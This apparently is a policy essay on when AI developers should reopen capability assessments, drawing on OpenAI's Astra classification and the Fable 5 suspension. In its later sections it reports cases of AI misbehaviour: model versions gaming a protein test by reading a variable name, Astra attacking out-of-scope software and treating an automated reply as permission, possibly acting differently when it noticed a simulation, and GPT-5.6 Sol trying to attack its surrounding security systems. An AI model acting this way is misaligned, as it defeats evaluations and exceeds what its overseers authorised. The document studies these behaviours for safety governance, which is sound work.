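The bar for a precaution depends on how much harm it would prevent and how much loss it would cause. Suppose a miss does 5,000 units of harm, spread evenly over 25 weeks, or 200 units a week. If blocking one narrow kind of laboratory advice would prevent half of that harm and cause a loss of 2 units a week, the block is worthwhile when the probability of a miss is above 2%. Withdrawing the whole model might prevent all the harm but cause a loss of 50 units a week, so it would be worthwhile only above 25%.

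| Step | Bar if a miss costs 500 | Bar if a miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Light-touch check | 1.6% | 0.15% |
| Narrow temporary block | 20% | 2% |
| Full reassessment, once a check is complete | 10% | 1% |
| Full reassessment without waiting for a check | 33% | 4.3% |

In these terms, the screenshot that raised the probability to 3% deserves a check whether the loss from a miss is 500 or 5,000, and a narrow block as well if it is 5,000. The stronger evidence, at 17%, should go to a check if the loss is 500 but straight to a full reassessment if it is 5,000. Developers can't measure probabilities this precisely. In practice, a reasonable bar for a check might be that a qualified reviewer can't quickly explain the evidence away, and the bar for a full reassessment might be that the check didn't explain it away either.

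Changing the conclusion is a different decision, because by then the developer has done the reassessment and has the results. It should ask whether all the evidence, taken together, still rules out that the model has reached the threshold. If it doesn't, that is enough for a precautionary finding. The developer needs reproduced results to state that the model definitely has the ability, or to lower its classification. OpenAI moved Astra in stages, from possibly Critical to Critical.

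A developer can also act without changing its conclusion. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for AI research, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely only on that judgement.

Claims that each fall short of the bar can meet it together. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise a 2% probability to about 16%, though neither alone would raise it to 10%. The developer should therefore keep rejected claims and review them when a similar one arrives. It also has to check that the reports are independent. The curl project, for example, often gets detailed duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on the same code.

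An AI developer shouldn't raise the bars just because its reviewers are tired. The curl project has gradually raised its requirements for classing a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability, partly to cope with the load. That is sensible for flaws that would hardly hurt anybody. A developer that did the same with claims about biological weapons would save a few days of work but risk a mass-casualty attack, so it should hire more reviewers instead.

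### A developer judging its own case

One objection is that the developer will set the bars too high, because it pays for the reassessment and loses money if it has to restrict a product, while most of the harm from a missed capability falls on other people. Suppose a miss causes 5,000 units of loss, and the developer would bear only a tenth of that. If it applies the formula correctly but counts only its own losses, its bar for a full reassessment rises from 1% to 10%. If a miss causes 500 units of loss, the bar rises from 10% to 100%, so the developer would never reopen anything.

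This can happen even when staff are honest. Nobody knows the true value of *H*, so a company can choose a convenient figure from a wide range and sincerely defend it.

If outsiders made the whole decision, the developer would reassess too often, because a reviewer who doesn't pay for reassessments has little reason to refuse one. In the example, reassessing everything is the most expensive policy if a miss costs 500. Outsiders also know less about the model. The more promising remedies leave the first decision with the developer but make it harder for the developer to refuse a reassessment without a good reason.

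Giving written reasons is the easiest remedy. The curl team promises that a human will acknowledge every report and that the team will explain each rejection. It now assesses less serious flaws in public, where anyone can comment. If someone makes a convincing case against a rejection, the team can reassess it, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). An AI developer couldn't discuss the biologist's transcripts this openly, but it could send its reasons to the biologist and keep a copy for outside reviewers. The biologist could then test a reason such as "students completed this step equally often without the model."

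Deadlines would stop a developer from refusing a claim by never answering it. Anthropic's experience is a good reason to avoid tight deadlines for finishing evaluations, but deciding whether to run a check takes much less time. A developer might promise to acknowledge a report within two working days, decide on a check within five, and finish the check within fifteen. If the check shows that a full reassessment is necessary, the developer can then set a realistic date for it.

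Outside review of refusals already exists in software security. The CVE Program, which runs a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, authorises organisations such as curl to assign entries for flaws in their own products. If one of them refuses to assign an entry, the reporter can appeal to the body above it. Red Hat, a software company that supervises some of these organisations, must keep a public contact for such disputes and record the disagreement in any entry it assigns as a result. Anyone who disagrees with Red Hat can appeal to MITRE, a non-profit at the top level. The program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* ends the process there unless a council of the supervising bodies chooses to intervene.

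These appeals have some effect. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a case in which a software vendor and another organisation disagreed about a flaw, and the other organisation eventually published the entry itself. The possibility of an appeal also helps reporters who never file one. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl considered dismissing every low-severity report to reduce its workload, but decided against it partly because someone else would then register the real vulnerabilities.

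Capability claims have no such appeals process. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a pilot programme, which it announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models and safety work from inside the company. These assessors could review rejected claims, since they will see internal material that an outside biologist can't. But their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, not whether OpenAI has misjudged a capability.

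Critics also doubt the assessment teams' independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves team members and can choose which employees they speak to. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found many safety researchers who thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

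Some of the terms are better than this criticism suggests. According to the announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. A reviewer of rejected claims would need at least these rights, and would also need to see every rejection, not only those the company selects.

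The reviewer would only need the power to order a light-touch check, not to change a capability assessment. Even an overly cautious reviewer would then put little burden on the developer. The developer could also agree that any claim it hasn't answered by the deadline goes to the reviewer automatically.

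## What to do once the assessment is reopened

Suppose the developer decides that the biologist's transcripts justify a full reassessment. Good tests may take a month or more, and people can keep using the model while they run. So the developer has to decide within days who will judge the new evidence and how far to restrict the model in the meantime.

### Who decides

Someone who didn't make the original judgement should lead the reassessment, because the original team has a reason to defend its tests. That team still has to supply its records and explain why it trusted the tests.

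OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no separate process for reopened assessments, so a reopened assessment would presumably go to the Safety Advisory Group like any other. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so the people reviewing the biologist's evidence may have approved the original finding. The group can ask independent experts for their opinions, and a reopened assessment is a good reason to do so.

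The group can reach one of three findings. If it finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends the matching safeguards and an assessment of how well they work. It can find that the model hasn't crossed the threshold if the automated tests stayed below the scores OpenAI set in advance. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive, such as a laboratory study.

The biologist should worry about a quick finding that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. The automated tests already missed the ability once, and rerunning them will probably produce the same reassuring scores. The group could still give weight to the transcripts, because OpenAI wants its decisions to reflect all the available evidence. But a deep dive should be the usual choice in a reopened case.

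OpenAI also has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly. Its example is "a change in our understanding of model safety that requires urgent response". This fits the biologist's case well, because only people's understanding of the model has changed. OpenAI can ask the group to process the report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate any immediate reaction with leadership. OpenAI sets no time limit for a fast-tracked decision.

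OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. This power is useful when someone has to restrict a model outside working hours. Using it to lift a restriction or close an awkward case is more worrying, since the same people are responsible for the company's revenue. A better rule would let any senior safety official impose a temporary precaution alone, but require the group's written recommendation before anyone removes it. OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions, but they may already have taken effect by then.

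### Stronger safeguards while the question is open

Before restricting anything, the developer should save the records it will need. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A developer that deletes its records after 30 days and takes five weeks to decide whether to reopen an assessment may no longer have the biologist's sessions.

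After reopening an assessment, the developer can classify the model as a precaution, applying the stronger safeguards as if it had already reached the threshold. In an early example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included tighter security around the model's weights and measures to stop people from getting its help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

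Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models had reached the threshold for ASL-3. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't concluded that the model had reached the threshold. It said that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic decided on the protections before the release, based on its own evaluations, so it didn't have to take anything away from existing users.

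A precaution on a released model takes away capabilities users already have, which is another reason to prefer a narrow block. In the biologist's case, the developer could still offer vetted researchers advice on the disputed laboratory step.

Precaution is much more burdensome at Critical, OpenAI's highest capability level. If a model reaches Critical, the Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model needs additional safeguards during development even if OpenAI only forecasts that it will reach Critical.

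A precautionary classification can also become permanent if the developer never settles whether the model has the capability. OpenAI was still making precautionary findings in biology in September 2026, when it classified Astra as High, more than a year after it did so for ChatGPT agent. This may be reasonable, since laboratory trials are expensive and the safeguards already exist. But the developer should set a date by which it will confirm the classification, lift it or explain why it needs more time.

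### Running better tests

Before choosing new tests, the developer needs to find out why the old ones missed the ability.

OpenAI describes several misleading tests in its system card for Astra. In one, a multiple-choice biology test with a threshold of 80%, the model scored about 63%. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability probably lies between the two, but a reviewer who saw only the lower score would have placed it below the test's threshold.

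Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. Astra got full marks on a public test of writing exploits for known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the task specified, then succeeded by exploiting a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

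In a protein test, some intermediate versions of the model used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many correct answers each question had. OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, and it has retired the test.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI moved Astra from possibly Critical to Critical in 25 days. Readers can tell from the public record which evidence was the company's own and which came from outside.

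| Date in 2026 | Step | Internal evidence | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out Critical | Evaluations from the previous few days, plus expert assessments | None cited, unless some of the unnamed experts were outsiders |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical | Benchmarks and expert-led tests on real software | None cited |
| 3 September | OpenAI publishes the system card and starts the release | The same tests in more detail | Results from organisations that tested the model before release |
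| 28 September | AISI reports on Astra's behaviour | None | AISI's simulations |
| 1 December | AISI reports on Astra's hacking ability | None | AISI's simulated company network |

OpenAI announced its first finding the day after reaching it. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work, including training and evaluation. OpenAI didn't say whether it had used the fast track.

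Eleven days later, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Many tasks were still on hold, but OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Other developers should also move this work first, because a precaution that keeps safety staff from using the model delays the reassessment.

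For the Critical classification, OpenAI relied partly on tests in which its experts gave Astra a goal but no ideas about how to reach it. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. If they had skipped this step, a critic could fairly have objected that the target wasn't properly hardened.

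Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a flaw that Astra found and exploited in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI published this result and still classified Astra as Critical, which is reasonable because the failed attempts in Irregular's tests don't cancel out the successful attack on the browser.

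OpenAI didn't cite the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the classification. It said on 7 August that Astra wasn't involved, and on 18 August it described the attack and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. It gave both as reasons for slowing development and strengthening its safeguards, however.

OpenAI also used the incident to design a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

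On 28 September, AISI published less reassuring results from a test of Astra before its public release, run in a simulation with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval. AISI warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

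AISI's September result was mainly about what Astra tends to do, so it gave OpenAI little reason to revisit a capability finding that was already at the highest level. But it did give OpenAI reason to re-examine its claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations used different tests, so both results could be correct, but someone who had read only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to do better.

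Stronger outside evidence about Astra's ability came on 1 December. AISI told Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to take control of part of a hardened, simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A Romanian news report, cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, puts the totals at 11 out of 11 for Astra and 12 out of 12 for the newer model. Eleven successes in a row suggest, with 95% confidence, that Astra's true success rate is at least about 76%.

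This test fits the part of the Critical threshold about devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. OpenAI's published evidence had mostly been about finding and exploiting individual flaws. The result supports the Critical classification, but it does not show that Astra could reliably break into a well-defended company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If OpenAI had left Astra at High in September, this result would have been a strong reason to reopen the assessment.

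### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

With Fable 5, the restriction came before most of the checking. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, after learning that the Amazon researchers had reported a way past the model's safeguards, and lifted them on 30 June. Users got the model back the next day.

On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the government's concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of what it believed was the same technique, and said the demonstration had turned up only minor, already known flaws.

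Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners. Because much weaker models could produce the same results, Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. The evidence concerned safeguards and gave Anthropic no reason to change its capability assessment. The company already considered the underlying model better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts.

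Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, they considered both extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

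Anthropic also made several commitments to the government when it announced the model's return:

- early access to new models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security
- prompt investigation of significant jailbreaks, and notice to the appropriate officials
- staff and computing power for joint testing and research

It didn't say whether the government had required any of these in exchange for lifting the controls.

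Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The best argument for the order is that nobody could be sure on 12 June that the technique wouldn't enable something more dangerous, and a suspension is easier to reverse than an attack. But rerunning the same requests on weaker models was a fairly quick check, and Anthropic had already started it by the day of the order. Temporarily blocking the technique and testing for a few more days might have made the suspension unnecessary.

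The suspension also affected people who had nothing to do with hacking. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, by the law firm Steptoe, advises against relying on a single model for any critical work.

### When the weights are public

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 and later add a classifier because it or its partners controlled the servers that ran the model. A developer that has released a model's weights has far fewer options.

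| Measure | Model available only through an API | Weights that people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Block a dangerous topic | The developer can do this for every user | Users can remove or ignore the block |
| Limit some abilities to vetted users | Possible | Impossible |
| Look for misuse | The developer can monitor requests | The developer can't see how people use their copies |
| Withdraw the model | Possible, at a cost to everyone who relies on it | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies still work |
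| Warn governments and defenders | Possible | Possible, and often the most useful step left |

Some protections, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, can stay with the weights. In October, AISI reported that this was effective for open-weight biological models that work with proteins, but might not survive fine-tuning. A developer also can't add this protection to a released model after learning that the model is more dangerous than expected.

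A developer should pause any plan to release a model's weights while reassessing it. The new tests should reflect the access people will have to the model. OpenAI, for example, says that its testing should include fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights.

Restricting an API model may only delay access to a dangerous ability, since somebody else may release an open model that has it. AISI found that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can use those months to prepare, but only if the developer warns them.

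### Telling people and closing the case

When the reassessment ends, the developer has to tell everyone who relied on the old conclusion. Inside the company, this includes teams that cleared other models by comparing them with this one. Outside, it includes businesses that build on the model, any regulators the law requires the company to inform, and possibly people who have to defend against the newly discovered ability. After AISI's December result, for example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If the biologist is right, health authorities and companies that make DNA to order may need a similar warning.

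The developer should publish a changed conclusion instead of quietly editing the old document. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of Astra's system card. On 22 September, it recorded that it had corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test. None of the changes listed up to 29 September altered a capability finding, but the same format would work for a change that did.

The developer should answer the biologist before it informs the public, explaining whether it reproduced the result, which parts of the threshold the evidence met, and what it has changed. If the prompts are dangerous, the developer can leave them out of its public account and still report what it found.

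To close the case, the developer needs to write down its finding and reasons, the tests it ran, and the evidence that would make it reopen the assessment again. For the biologist's claim, a record with invented figures might look like this:

- Finding: the model remains below the threshold. Of 40 novices who used the model, 9 completed the disputed step, compared with 8 of 40 who didn't use it.
- Tests: the biologist's prompts on the public and low-refusal versions, stronger elicitation with fine-tuning, and the laboratory trial. A trial of this size would miss a doubling of the success rate about half the time.
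- Evidence that would reopen the case: an independent trial in which the model at least doubles novices' success at this step, a new method that raises its laboratory troubleshooting score above 60%, or a real attempt to make a weapon with its help.

Stating the trial's weakness would make it harder for the developer to justify removing every precaution. The developer might keep a narrow block on the disputed step until someone runs a larger trial.

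OpenAI's current commitments cover part of such a record. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, it publishes the scope of its testing and the reasons for its decision. But it doesn't specifically promise to publish the results of reassessing a model that people are already using.

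OpenAI writes that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change" its biology finding for Astra, but doesn't specify what result would be enough.
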